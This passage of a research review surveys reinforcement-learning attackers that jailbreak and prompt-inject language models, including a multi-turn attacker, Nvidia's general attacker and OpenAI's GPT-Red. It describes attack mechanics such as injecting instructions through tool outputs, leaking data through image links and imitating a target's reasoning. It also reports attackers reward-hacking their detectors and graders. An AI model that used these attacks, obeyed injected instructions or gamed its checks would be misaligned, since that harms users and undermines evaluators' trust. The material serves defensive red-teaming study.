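R is the harm score that Llama Guard gives a message in its context. The first term rewards a harmful reply. The second penalizes a harmful message from the attacker, which a filter might catch. V₁ is the expected value of continuing from the new state of the conversation, and the discount γ is 0.99.

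Suppose a blunt request has a harm score of 0.9. If the target refuses, the turn earns −0.9. Even if the target complies with a reply that scores 0.95, the turn earns only 0.05. A harmless opening question earns about 0, but it may lead to a second message that scores 0.1 and draws a reply that scores 0.9. The guide behind the opening question is then worth 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.79. Training an attacker only on immediate reward would not favor that question over small talk.

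σ appears in the value equation, but R does not depend on it, so the attacker gets the same reward for the wrong kind of harm as for the kind requested. OpenAI's attackers drifted from their goals when a general harm score made up half of their success reward, and here such a score makes up all of it. In one printed conversation, the goal concerns self-harm but the target's final reply encourages bullying.

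The low-level policy also needs to learn which words in a message mattered. The program takes the five tokens with the largest attention weights inside Llama Guard, blanks them out one or two at a time, and measures how far the message's score falls. A token's credit is the average fall over all the versions that omit it. This requires scoring 15 versions, compared with 820 for blanking every token and pair in a 40-token message.

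Blanking pairs matters when two words carry the same meaning. Suppose a message scores 0.8, still scores 0.8 when either one of two key words is blanked, and scores 0.2 when both are. Blanking one word at a time gives neither word any credit. Blanking the pair as well lowers the score by 0.6, so each word gets the average of 0 and 0.6, which is 0.3. This method worked better than blanking only single tokens, spreading the reward evenly over the message, or giving more of it to later tokens.

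### Results against other attackers

Both levels are adapted versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Belaire and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of the target's first five replies was harmful. They tested targets that saw the whole conversation and targets that saw only the latest message. Showing only the latest message is a common simplification that makes attacks easier to hide.

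The table includes those of the seven competing methods that came second in at least one column. WildTeaming combines known tactics into new prompts, X-Teaming uses several language models to plan and revise a conversation, and HARM and MTSA train attackers for conversations.

| Attacker | Llama-3.1-8B, latest message | Llama-3.1-8B, whole conversation | GPT-5.4-mini, latest message | GPT-5.4-mini, whole conversation |
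|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level attacker | 75.2% | 62.5% | 35.0% | 41.0% |
| WildTeaming | 65.0% | 10.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| X-Teaming | 50.5% | 41.0% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| MTSA | 33.3% | 28.4% | 31.5% | 8.0% |
| HARM | 10.2% | 17.5% | 24.7% | 20.0% |

The two-level attacker led in every column, by the widest margins when the target received the whole conversation. Part of that lead may come from the test itself, because methods designed for single messages received the conversation as one long prompt, which they were not built to use.

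The five-turn limit may also have hurt some competitors. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five conversational attacks under equal budgets. X-Teaming, which normally restarts with a new strategy when one fails, lost 16 to 31 percentage points when limited to ten exchanges with no restarts. Crescendo, which always escalates gradually from a harmless opening, changed by at most 5 points. Belaire and colleagues did not include Crescendo in their comparison.

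With 30 turns and the whole conversation visible, the two-level attacker succeeded on 95% of HarmBench goals against Llama-3.1-8B and 55% against GPT-4o. The best competing results were 86% and 35%.

### What the ablation isolates

To find out what each level contributed, Belaire and colleagues left one or both untrained, or removed the high level altogether.

| Version | High level | Low level | Success within five turns |
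|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Trained | Trained | 75.2% |
| High level frozen | Untrained | Trained | 47.0% |
| Low level frozen | Trained | Untrained | 40.7% |
| Low level alone | None | Trained | 31.2% |
| No training | Untrained | Untrained | 2.1% |

The most informative comparison is between the second and fourth rows. Only the low level learned in both, and they differ only in whether an untrained model supplied guides. The guides added about 16 points, and training the model that wrote them added another 28. A learned proposer therefore seems to matter more here than in the 2019 ant experiments, where random goals usually worked about as well as learned ones.

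However, removing the high level changes more than the hierarchy. The low-level policy normally learns about the final goal through its guide. Without a guide, it must either work without the goal or receive it in another form, and the description of the ablation does not specify which. An attacker without a high level may also lose a filter that the full system uses during training, when the low-level policy writes several candidate messages and usually keeps the one with the highest Q₁. A fairer comparison would use a single policy that sees the final goal and filters its messages in the same way.

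The 75.2% also matches the easier setting, in which the target sees only the latest message, so the ablation may not apply to full conversations. Belaire and colleagues state that each partly frozen version outperforms the competing methods, but in that setting only the fully trained system beat WildTeaming (65.0%) and X-Teaming (50.5%).

HarmBench supplies every final goal, so the hierarchy proposes only ways to reach them. The success rate does not measure how much of HarmBench's list the attacker covered, because any harmful reply counts as a success, even if it is not the one requested.

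### How varied the attacks were

The two-level attacker's messages had an average embedding distance of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for the template version, 0.72 for X-Teaming and 0.55 for the low level alone. Belaire and colleagues did not reward the attacker for variety, and they credit the guides with preventing mode collapse.

They calculated these distances within each of HarmBench's groups of related goals, then averaged over the groups. This removes most of the variety from attacking different subjects, which is sensible for a study of attack methods. But each group still contains many separate requests, and the score doesn't measure how many kinds of failure the attacker caused.

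A guide can also raise the embedding distance without changing the attack much. A worried parent and a chief executive would word the same question differently, but both versions may exploit the same weakness. *CoFiBreak* (2026) distinguishes variety of strategy, meaning the technique an attack uses, from variety of content, which embedding distance measures. *PIPETTE* (2026) found that attackers trained by reinforcement learning could satisfy a diversity reward by rewording a few strategies, while their estimated coverage of unseen attacks levelled off.

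Belaire and colleagues have some direct evidence about strategy. The template version did not settle on one fixed sequence of guides, though it often began by asking for clarification and then moved to a wider range of personas. They did not report how many of these sequences led to success. They also did not give a diversity score for the untrained attacker, which Tava used as the baseline to measure how much variety training removed. The 0.92 could therefore be higher or lower than the attacker's score before training.

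### Auto-RT: strategies that fit many goals

*Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separates strategy from wording in single-message attacks. A strategy generator writes a general way of framing requests without seeing any particular goal. A rephraser then applies that strategy to one harmful request. Both models are copies of Vicuna-7B, and only the generator learns.

Because a strategy is not tied to a goal, the researchers could train on half of the HarmBench requests they used and test on the other half. Their main score is the average success rate of the best 100 strategies on the unseen requests. A strategy scores well only if it works for many goals, so this score tests strategies more directly than Belaire and colleagues' success rate does.

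Auto-RT adds two mechanisms to ordinary reinforcement learning. The first checks, before sending a message to the target, that the strategy differs from earlier ones and that the rephrased request still asks for the original harm. If either check fails, the attempt ends with a penalty. The second lets the generator learn from strategies that almost work, by using a copy of the target with weakened safety training. An attack earns 0 if it fails on the copy, 1 if it works only on the copy, and 2 if it also works on the real target.

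With both mechanisms, Auto-RT outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on 15 of 16 target models and nearly tied on the other. On Gemma 2 2B, the score rose from 6% to 48%. Both versions had a separate generator and rephraser, so the comparison shows the effect of the two mechanisms but not of the separation. The separation alone did not guarantee good results, since the ordinary version did worse on nine of the 16 targets than an untrained attacker given four example strategies.

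Liu and colleagues also measured variety by defending each target against the first round of strategies and attacking it again. Against Gemma 2 2B, Auto-RT still succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 3% for ordinary reinforcement learning. This is a more practical test than embedding distance, because rewording a blocked strategy should not be enough to succeed. However, against one target Auto-RT's success rate rose from 12% to 42% after the defence, so the second-round results may reflect changes in the target as well as Auto-RT's ability to find new strategies.

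### Choosing strategies from a list

Several studies from 2026 compare ways of choosing a strategy when the attacker already has a list. *TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) arranges strategies in a tree that runs from broad families to specific tactics. The attacker chooses a branch at each level, then uses the result of the attack to update its preferences along the whole path. A success with one tactic therefore makes the attacker more likely to choose related tactics.

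In Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh's most useful comparison, the attacker had the same 36 strategies either as a tree or as a flat list, and the same model wrote the messages. Each version attempted 52 goals on each of seven targets. Every attack on one target failed, and on the other six the tree version succeeded on 247 of 312 goals and the flat version on 241. The tree was ahead on five targets, but on four of them by a single goal. When they repeated their main system on 30 goals, its success rate against one target varied by 10 percentage points between runs, so the six-goal difference could easily be chance. The tree therefore showed little benefit, in a test that isolates the effect of arranging the strategies better than Belaire and colleagues' ablation isolates the effect of its hierarchy.

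Even choosing strategies at random can work well. *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (2026) describes an attacker whose success rate fell only from 100% to 94% when random selection replaced its strategy planner, while the average number of queries rose from 1.90 to 3.24. The planner mainly saved queries, but it could not have raised the success rate by more than six percentage points, because random selection already reached 94%.

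An attacker may not need a list of strategies. Zhang and colleagues compared the message writers from Crescendo and X-Teaming, using the same rules for revising messages and restarting. Crescendo's writer follows one fixed strategy but produces a different conversation each time, while X-Teaming's received a new strategy for every run. Crescendo reached most of the goals it ever would within the first few runs, while X-Teaming improved gradually and eventually caught up. Random variation in the conversation worked about as well as a pool of named strategies. But the two writers also differ in other ways, and the experiment counted goals reached, not the different weaknesses behind them.

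Conversation length complicates all such comparisons. *SoK* (2026), a review of conversational attacks, notes that carefully planned strategies tend to produce longer conversations, and that existing evaluations do not vary planning while holding length fixed, or the reverse. A plan may therefore appear to help when the target is responding to the accumulated context instead.

### Planners for simulated network attacks

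A planner could matter more when an attack takes hundreds of steps. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) tested attackers on a simulated company network guarded by five automated defenders. Every 20 steps, a language model chose a tactic, a target machine and a level of risk. A controller trained by reinforcement learning then chose the individual actions.

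The combined attacker broke into at least one machine in 91% to 100% of episodes, depending on the language model and whether it kept notes on earlier episodes. The best of 14 language models working alone did so in 30% of episodes. The controller alone never succeeded, and it repeated the same reconnaissance action at nearly every step.

This result is weaker evidence for hierarchy than it looks, because the reward favoured the combined attacker. Its controller received extra reward for matching the planner's choice, and Shaikh and colleagues did not adjust the remaining rewards for a controller working alone. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning without a planner could do better than 0%.

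A follow-up by Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues (2026), *No One Architecture Fits All*, supports that caution. They trained both levels of an attacker by reinforcement learning, with a different reward and no language model. In the same simulated environment, this attacker disrupted at least one machine in up to 78.5% of episodes, compared with 18.0% for the best attacker that used language models at both levels. On another simulated network with 1,010 machines, the corresponding figures were 0% and 55.0%. The trained attacker broke into its first machine there but almost never gained full control of it. Every attacker in the follow-up had two levels, so neither study compares a hierarchy with a single policy given a reward designed for it.

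## Nvidia's attacker tested on goals it had not seen

Testers often need to add goals after training an attacker because they discover new kinds of failure. Training another attacker for each new goal would be slow. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia asked whether an attacker trained on some goals can pursue others it did not see in training.

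### From a one-sentence goal to training prompts

People write each goal in a sentence, and a large language model lists 100 specific examples of it and 20 ways to disguise a request for it. For malware, an example states what the program should do, and a disguise might present the request as academic research. One example and one disguise fill a template, so a single goal can yield about 2,000 different prompts. The attacker then writes a message that combines the example with the suggested disguise.

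A large model also writes five yes-or-no questions about the target's reply, where "yes" means the failure occurred. A smaller model answers these questions during training. Each goal therefore has its own criterion, as with OpenAI's 2024 attacker. Padmakumar and colleagues tried two judges, a fixed model and the target itself, and training generally went better when the target judged its own replies. This choice could miss some failures, because a target that does not recognize a reply as harmful may both give that reply and mark it as safe.

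The attacker is Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters, trained on 36,220 of these prompts. In the best setup, an attack earns 1 if it works and 0 if it fails, and the attacker loses 0.2 if the program can't find an attack in its output. The attacker writes five attacks for each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Like the students in the maze experiments, the attacker learns most when its attempts have mixed results. This was likely from the start, because the untrained model succeeded about 34% of the time on the training goals.

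### Success on familiar and unfamiliar goals

Twelve of the 15 training goals concern offensive language, such as insults, slurs, threats and sexual remarks. The other three are to make the target abandon its rules, print software product keys, and print the codes used to test antivirus programs. The held-out goals mostly concern computer security. They include getting the target to produce malware, control codes that can manipulate a terminal, and code that imports software packages that do not exist. Criminals can exploit an invented package name by publishing a malicious package under it.

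The researchers scored the held-out goals with garak, an open-source testing tool. Its probes send prompts to a model, and its detectors analyse the responses (*garak*, 2024). Some detectors look for keywords and others use trained classifiers (garak, *Understanding detectors*). None of the detectors for the held-out goals contributed to the general attacker's training reward.

On new prompts for the training goals, the best attacker succeeded 85% of the time on average, compared with 33.89% for the untrained model. On the held-out goals, it succeeded 29.35% of the time, compared with 20.87%. Training therefore reduced failed attacks by about 77% on the training goals but only 11% on the held-out goals. Different judges scored the two sets of goals, so the gap between 85% and 29.35% may partly reflect how strict each judge was. Comparing the trained and untrained attackers on the same goals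 avoids this problem.

The researchers trained this attacker against Gemma-3-12b-it and chose it for its success on the training goals. The best checkpoint trained against Qwen3-8B did better on the held-out goals, at 37.8%. Three passes through the training data gave the best results on the training goals, but success on some held-out goals peaked after one pass, possibly because the attacker was overfitting to the training goals. A tester who selects an attacker by its success on familiar goals may therefore discard one that works better on new goals. Setting aside a few goals solely for choosing between checkpoints would reduce this risk.

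These results show that some of what the attacker learned carried over to new goals. Wallace and colleagues later examined this transfer at a larger scale. The comparison does not isolate the effect of separating goals from attacks, because the untrained model received the same goals, examples and disguises. The proposer may account for some of that model's 20.87% success rate.

### What an average success rate can hide

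For some held-out goals, the success rate was zero before and after training. You can't tell from an average how many such goals there are. The table shows three invented attackers that each average a 30% success rate over ten goals, with ten independent attempts per goal.

| Success on each goal | Average success | Goals reached, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on three goals, 0% on seven | 30% | 3.0 |
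| 50% on six goals, 0% on four | 30% | 6.0 |
| 30% on all ten goals | 30% | 9.7 |

Nvidia's attacker cannot match the bottom row because it never reached some of its goals. Those goals also lower the average gain from training. For example, if it had never reached a third of the goals, the overall gain of 8.5 percentage points would mean an average gain of 12.7 points on the rest.

Using several attackers can still leave many attack scenarios unreached. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*, tested four automated red-teaming services on 46 scenarios in ten real applications, including a coding assistant and a banking assistant. They checked each result against records of what the application had done instead of relying on the service's own report. The services' success rates ranged from 21.0% to 25.4%, but together they succeeded in only 18 scenarios, leaving 28 that none of them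 reached. If the rates give every scenario equal weight, each service reached at least ten scenarios, so the four must have found many of the same failures.

### When the goal changes before it reaches the attacker

Padmakumar and colleagues traced some of the zeros to the proposer. When it expanded a goal, it sometimes changed the details so much that the attacker pursued something the detector did not measure.

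One such goal was to leak private data through an image link. In this attack, the target's reply includes an image whose web address contains the data. When the user's software loads the image, it sends the data to whoever controls that address. The generated prompts did not make clear that the reply had to contain an image, but garak's basic detector for this failure only counts image addresses with a filled-in parameter, so it would miss an ordinary link containing the same data. garak's separate detector for ordinary links might have counted some of these attacks as successes.

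If we ignore false alarms, the measured success rate is roughly a product of three quantities:

(share of prompts that preserve the goal) × (success rate on those prompts) × (share of successes that the detector recognizes).

Suppose the attacker succeeds 60% of the time on prompts that preserve the goal, and the detector recognizes every success. If half of the prompts preserve the goal, the measured rate is 30%, and if none do, it is zero. Training the attacker mainly raises the 60% success rate, so it can't make up for the proposer losing the goal. Padmakumar and colleagues recommend checking goal descriptions carefully when a detector already exists. A tester could also write a reply that fulfils one of the generated examples and see whether the detector flags it.

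The precision of a goal's wording can affect success even when the detector fits. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) rewrote instructions from five real red-teaming exercises so that each version named one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest level named only physical harm, the next named loss of life, and the most specific named instructions for making a particular poison. One attacker followed all 45 versions against five targets. The table gives the share of its attacks that succeeded.

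| Kind of harm | Broad | Intermediate | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a person's autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Broad and specific goals both worked better than intermediate ones only for psychological harm, although the bottom row suggests a general pattern. For the other two kinds of harm, each added detail lowered the success rate. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe harm triggers refusals in well-guarded models, and that a narrow goal can also restrict the attacker's search. A broad goal lets the attacker choose whichever harm is easiest to elicit, so its higher success rate does not necessarily mean that it uncovers more kinds of failure. They conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision", because an exercise is unlikely to reveal harms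 that its instructions leave out.

### Training on one goal with one detector

Before building the general attacker, Padmakumar and colleagues trained separate attackers on single goals, using the garak detector for each goal as the reward. This usually raised the success rate, but the attacks were simpler and the attackers sometimes exploited the detector. When the prompt contained an example attack, an attacker could learn to copy it unless the reward penalized copying.

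The malware goal led to a clearer case of reward hacking. garak's malware detector flags a reply if it contains code in any of several programming languages. The attacker learned to ask vaguely for a security-related script, which often produced some code and earned the reward whether or not the code was harmful. A more discriminating detector would be hard to build, because code that is malicious when an intruder runs it can be legitimate when an administrator does. The detector also missed some code in the target's replies, including code in PowerShell, which it did not cover.

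The researchers found no significant reward hacking by the general attacker. Its requests were more detailed, and it was more likely to use the example and disguise in its prompt. They credit the detailed prompts and the varied criteria. However, the general attacker had more goals and a different kind of judge, so we can't tell from the comparison which change helped. Training an attacker on many goals with crude detectors, or on one goal with a good set of questions, would help separate the two effects.

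Keeping the detectors out of training makes the held-out gain more credible, because the attacker had no opportunity to learn their flaws. The 85% on the training goals has less protection, since a language-model judge supplied both the reward and the final score. But the detectors' errors still affect the held-out results. Suppose a detector recognizes a share r of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless replies. If the true success rate is p, the measured rate is

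p · r + (1 − p) · f.

If r and f stay the same, training that raises the true rate from p₁ to p₂ raises the measured rate by (p₂ − p₁)(r − f), so these errors make the gain look smaller than it is. With r = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the measured gain of 8.5 points would correspond to a true gain of about 10.6.

Training the attacker may also change the detector's error rates. In some of the malware tests, the target refused the exact request but supplied code for something related, and the detector counted the reply as a success. If the trained attacker provoked more of these partial refusals, f would rise and part of the measured gain would come from detector errors.

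The detectors for invented packages make a different kind of error because they compare each package name with a dated list. Garak's documentation warns that a detector may flag a real package as invented if the package is newer than the list. A detector can also miss an invented package if someone published a real one under the same name after the model's knowledge ends but before the list was made. Garak's developers measure detectors against labelled replies, but garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* notes that they have not evaluated every detector.

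### Diversity and unstable training

Padmakumar and colleagues measured diversity by comparing the text embeddings of successful attacks on the same goal. On average, the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse than those of the best trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, those with higher success rates tended to have more diverse attacks.

The basic reward did not encourage variety. The researchers attribute the variety that remained to the examples and disguises in the prompts, which the attacker usually followed. Comparing attacks on a single goal removes differences between goals, but those attacks still concern many different examples. Some of the measured diversity therefore came from the proposer, so the score does not measure how many methods the attacker had learned.

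The researchers also tried a reward for diversity. The untrained model wrote a set of reference attacks, and the attacker got a higher reward when a new attack differed from them. This reward does not directly require the new attacks to differ from one another. If every reference attack had an embedding of (1, 0), the attacker could get the full diversity reward by repeatedly writing attacks with an embedding of (0, 1).

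That did not happen in the successful run, which used Qwen3-8B as both target and judge for one pass through the data. Compared with the same setup without the diversity reward, success fell slightly on the training goals and rose on the held-out goals, and the attacks were more diverse than even the untrained model's. When the researchers added the same reward to their best setup, with Gemma as target and judge and three passes, training collapsed and success on the training goals fell to an extremely low level. They gave success and diversity equal weight in both cases and lacked the computing power to try other weights. Each pass took about 15 hours on two eight-GPU machines. All the results come from single runs, so the collapse could be due to the settings or to chance.

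## GPT-Red: goals set by the test environment

Nvidia's attacker never reached some of its goals, partly because the prompts generated from those goals no longer matched what the detector measured. A test environment can reduce this problem by supplying the goal, the place where the attack goes and the check for success together. OpenAI used such environments to train GPT-Red, an attacker it presented in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues describe the training run as the largest documented one devoted to safety. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its reinforcement learning used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent production models.

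GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections. Some are indirect, like those of OpenAI's 2024 attackers. Others are direct, arriving as ordinary messages meant to override the application developer's instructions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier use of reinforcement learning to red-team the company's browser agent.

### One round of training

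The targets, which the paper calls defenders, learn at the same time as the attacker. A round of training has seven steps:

1. The program samples an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one of the targets.
2. It selects a place for the attack, usually the output of a tool, and a goal that fits the situation, such as making the target send a secret key to an outside address.
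3. GPT-Red receives the goal and some context, typically the user's latest request and the original content at that place. It tries attacks on the target, revises them and submits one.
4. Automated checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the target continues its task from there.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the target does what the goal describes. The target earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task.
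7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The proposer is whatever selects the environment and the goal in the first two steps. Wallace and colleagues don't describe a trained model for this role. They built most of the environments by converting tasks that OpenAI's models already trained on, such as browsing the web, reading email and writing code. The range of situations can therefore grow as the models learn to do more, but the range of goals depends on what the designers thought to include for each situation.

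In the indirect tasks, GPT-Red earns a reward only for the assigned goal, whereas the attackers in Beutel et al. (2024) could earn half of their success reward from any harmful reply. But some of the direct tasks accept a violation of any of the developer's instructions, so the attacker can pick whichever is easiest to break.

The trial attacks in step 3 do not count towards the reward, so GPT-Red is free to experiment. To measure how much feedback from such trials helps, Wallace and colleagues tested a model that had not been trained as an attacker, giving it a fixed number of queries. It succeeded on more tasks when it could see the result of each attempt before writing the next than when it made the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage was clearest when it had many queries. Some of GPT-Red's strength therefore comes from feedback during the attack.

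### Training against many targets

Training both sides together works like an automatic curriculum. In a smaller experiment with one attacker and one target, the attacker found a method that worked, the target learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. Simple attempts to override instructions appeared early, and more elaborate attacks later. Later versions of the attacker also did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the target, so they had not forgotten how to beat older targets.

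Even when the target kept learning, mode collapse was common in preliminary runs with a single target, with the attacker often settling on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against a target that did not learn. These attackers worked mainly on that target, did worse on others and were more likely to collapse, but the paper gives no figures for this.

The remedy was to train against many targets, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack. The table uses invented success rates for four attack methods to show why this can help.

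| Method | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| A | 90% | 10% | 10% | 37% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 10% | 37% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 90% | 37% |

An attacker that faces only Target 1 does best by always using method A. If it faces all three targets but cannot tell them apart, it does best by always using the general method, so adding targets has not made its attacks more varied. An attacker that can query the target first can work out which one it faces and choose A, B or C accordingly, which raises its success rate to 90%. Varying the method therefore raises the success rate only if the attacker can probe its target and no general method works better than the specialized ones. If the general method succeeded 95% of the time, the attacker would use it on every target.

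In one experiment, an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine targets that did not learn. Wallace and colleagues then tried the attacks it had found for each target on the other eight. The attacks did not always work, and the researchers interpret this as a sign that GPT-Red had learned to find each target's particular weaknesses.

Attacks can fail to transfer for other reasons. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. They reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the others between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. An attack may therefore fail on a second target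 because that target is stronger. Failure to transfer in either direction between two targets would be stronger evidence of specialization. Chance also plays a part, since many attacks failed when rerun on the same model they had worked on before.

Even if GPT-Red does tailor its attacks to its targets, adding targets mostly varies the methods it uses, because the environments still determine which failures it tries to cause. The preliminary runs suggest that goals alone were not enough to keep the methods varied, and Tava found the same with attackers that were given a harmful behaviour to elicit. But OpenAI's experiments do not include an attacker without goals, so they cannot show how much the goals contributed.

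### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained attackers and targets together on a much smaller scale. A single model with 3 to 14 billion parameters plays both roles. As the attacker, it rewrites a seed prompt from a fixed list of 26,000. Half of the seeds are harmful requests to disguise, and half are harmless requests to make look suspicious. The attacker wins if the target gives a harmful reply or refuses a harmless request. The second condition stops the target from learning to refuse everything.

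A result from game theory motivates this design. Suppose a judge scores each reply from −1 to 1, with negative scores for unsafe replies and 0 for a plain refusal. The target can always guarantee a score of 0 by refusing. If some prompt still drew a negative score, the attacker could do better by switching to that prompt. So at equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its own policy, no prompt draws a reply that the judge scores as unsafe. This result requires an attacker that would find any such prompt. A collapsed attacker may stop improving because it no longer explores new prompts, which leaves other failures in place. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training is unlikely to reach the exact equilibrium.

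They compared their co-trained attacker with one trained against a fixed target. Co-training made the attacks 17.8% more diverse, as measured by embedding similarity. In a more informative test, they used GPT-4o to sort the attacks into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against a fixed target used one tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, while the co-trained attacker used no single tactic for more than 30%.

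The co-trained model also reasons privately before it writes. Without that step, co-training produced the least diverse attacks of the three versions, so a changing target was not enough here either. It is unclear why a single target was enough when the attacker could reason but often failed in OpenAI's preliminary runs, because the two projects differ in their tasks, their scale and whether the two sides share a model.

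The study also shows how an attacker can drift from its goals. The attacker with a fixed target often wrote about disinformation campaigns, whatever its seed concerned. It was rewarded for staying faithful to the seed, but the judge checked only whether the rewritten prompt was harmful or harmless like the original, so the attacker could turn a request about hacking into one about disinformation without losing this reward. Even by this loose measure, faithfulness fell to about 60%. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless seeds, an attacker that ignored them and always wrote harmful prompts would score 50%.

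Co-training made the targets safer on most benchmarks, but it left failures that the attacker could not search for because it writes single prompts. X-Teaming, which attacks over a whole conversation, still succeeded 62% to 80% of the time against the three trained Qwen models, compared with 76% to 88% before training.

### Validity checks and ambiguous rules

An attacker that controls a simulated environment can win by cheating, for example by altering files that a real intruder could not reach. OpenAI's environments therefore specify what GPT-Red can control and what counts as success. GPT-Red may change only one tool response or a small set of unprotected files, and the environment's program usually inserts the attack for it. Further checks can limit the attack's length or require it to match the format of the tool's normal output. If GPT-Red replaces an image, the new one must still contain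 the information the target needs for its original task.

A smaller group of environments rewards GPT-Red for eliciting prohibited content and applies two extra filters. One rejects attacks that already contain the prohibited content and only require the target to transform it, for example by translating it, because the reply would give the user no new information. The other rejects attacks that do not resemble a plausible conversation.

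Wallace and colleagues inspected the results and judged the checks highly effective. The accuracy the checks need depends on the target. If invalid attacks always work and the checks miss 5% of them, cheating earns an average reward of 0.05. That is worse than using valid attacks against a target they beat 30% of the time, but better against a target they beat only 3% of the time. As targets improve, errors in the checks that once made little difference can start to determine what the attacker learns.

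The checks also cannot establish whether a valid attack caused a real failure. In one direct task, the developer's instructions banned certain symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The grading program counted the Chinese characters as banned symbols, although the developer probably did not mean to ban a language. In another task, the attacker divided its message into labelled parts, which made it unclear which part a rule applied to. The target followed a reasonable reading of the rule, but the grader recorded a failure.

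Wallace and colleagues call ambiguous cases of the first kind a common trick of their attackers. The attacks follow the rules about what the attacker may change, so this form of reward hacking passes the validity checks. Targets may also learn the grader's interpretation of a rule instead of becoming harder to manipulate. The risk is greatest in the direct tasks, where a program often checks the exact wording of a reply. Checking whether a target sent a file to an outside address leaves less room for interpretation.

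### Results on new scenarios

To test GPT-Red on unfamiliar goals, OpenAI recreated scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, with GPT-5.1 as the target. Each scenario specifies the harmful action and where the attacker must place the attack, so an attacker that succeeds has also followed its assigned goal. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

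The 13% figure for humans is hard to interpret because it matches neither the failure rate per attempt nor the share of scenarios in which a model failed at least once. In the competition, no model failed in more than 8.5% of attempts, but even Claude Opus 4.5, which failed in the smallest share of scenarios, failed at least once in 13 of 37 (35%). The 13% may be a rate per submitted attack, since people could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, and about 13% of submissions succeeded across all the models. If so, comparing it with the share of scenarios that GPT-Red solved after many queries overstates the difference. GPT-5.1 also joined the competition partway through and drew fewer attempts than the other models.

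With a single attempt and no access to the target, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers. Access to the target improved its results considerably, and GPT-Red did better still with the same number of queries. Both attackers started from the same model and received the same goals, so the remaining difference comes from GPT-Red's training, though it is unclear from this comparison which part of that training mattered.

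In a second test, the attackers had to extract private data from a coding agent in ten different tasks. They could choose which task to attack next and apply what they had learned from earlier ones, which gave them a small part of the proposer's role. Over three runs each, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also achieved all three goals the researchers set it against a real vending machine run by an AI agent, including cutting a price and cancelling another customer's order.

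These tests measure coverage of a list of goals that people wrote. They are a weaker measure of the variety of methods, because one method can work in many scenarios. In the competition, a single template with small changes succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's attacks are strongly diverse even within one environment, but they base this on inspection, not a count.

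They also warn that GPT-Red's results do not mean it is generally better than people, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it does not consider. Its best-known discovery is an attack that imitates the target's reasoning, so that the target mistakes the attacker's instructions for its own conclusions. People in the competition also used this approach, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. GPT-Red found it independently, but the example does not show that GPT-Red finds kinds of failure that people miss.

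### Later models

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red then succeeded less than 4% of the time on the competition scenarios, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that failure rates were higher when attacks arrived through tools and outside content.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran new rounds of testing in 2026 with what it called its "latest internal red-teaming attackers". It used GPT-Red again for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the two models it released to ChatGPT users in October. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article by 鲍 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, and Luna resisted 99.79% and 95.80%.

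When the same attacker is used for both training and testing, a falling success rate shows that the targets have learned to resist that attacker's methods, but the test cannot reveal failures that the attacker never looks for. Human attacks from the competition are a more independent check. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them except one, which the grader had wrongly counted as a success. However, people had written those attacks for older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

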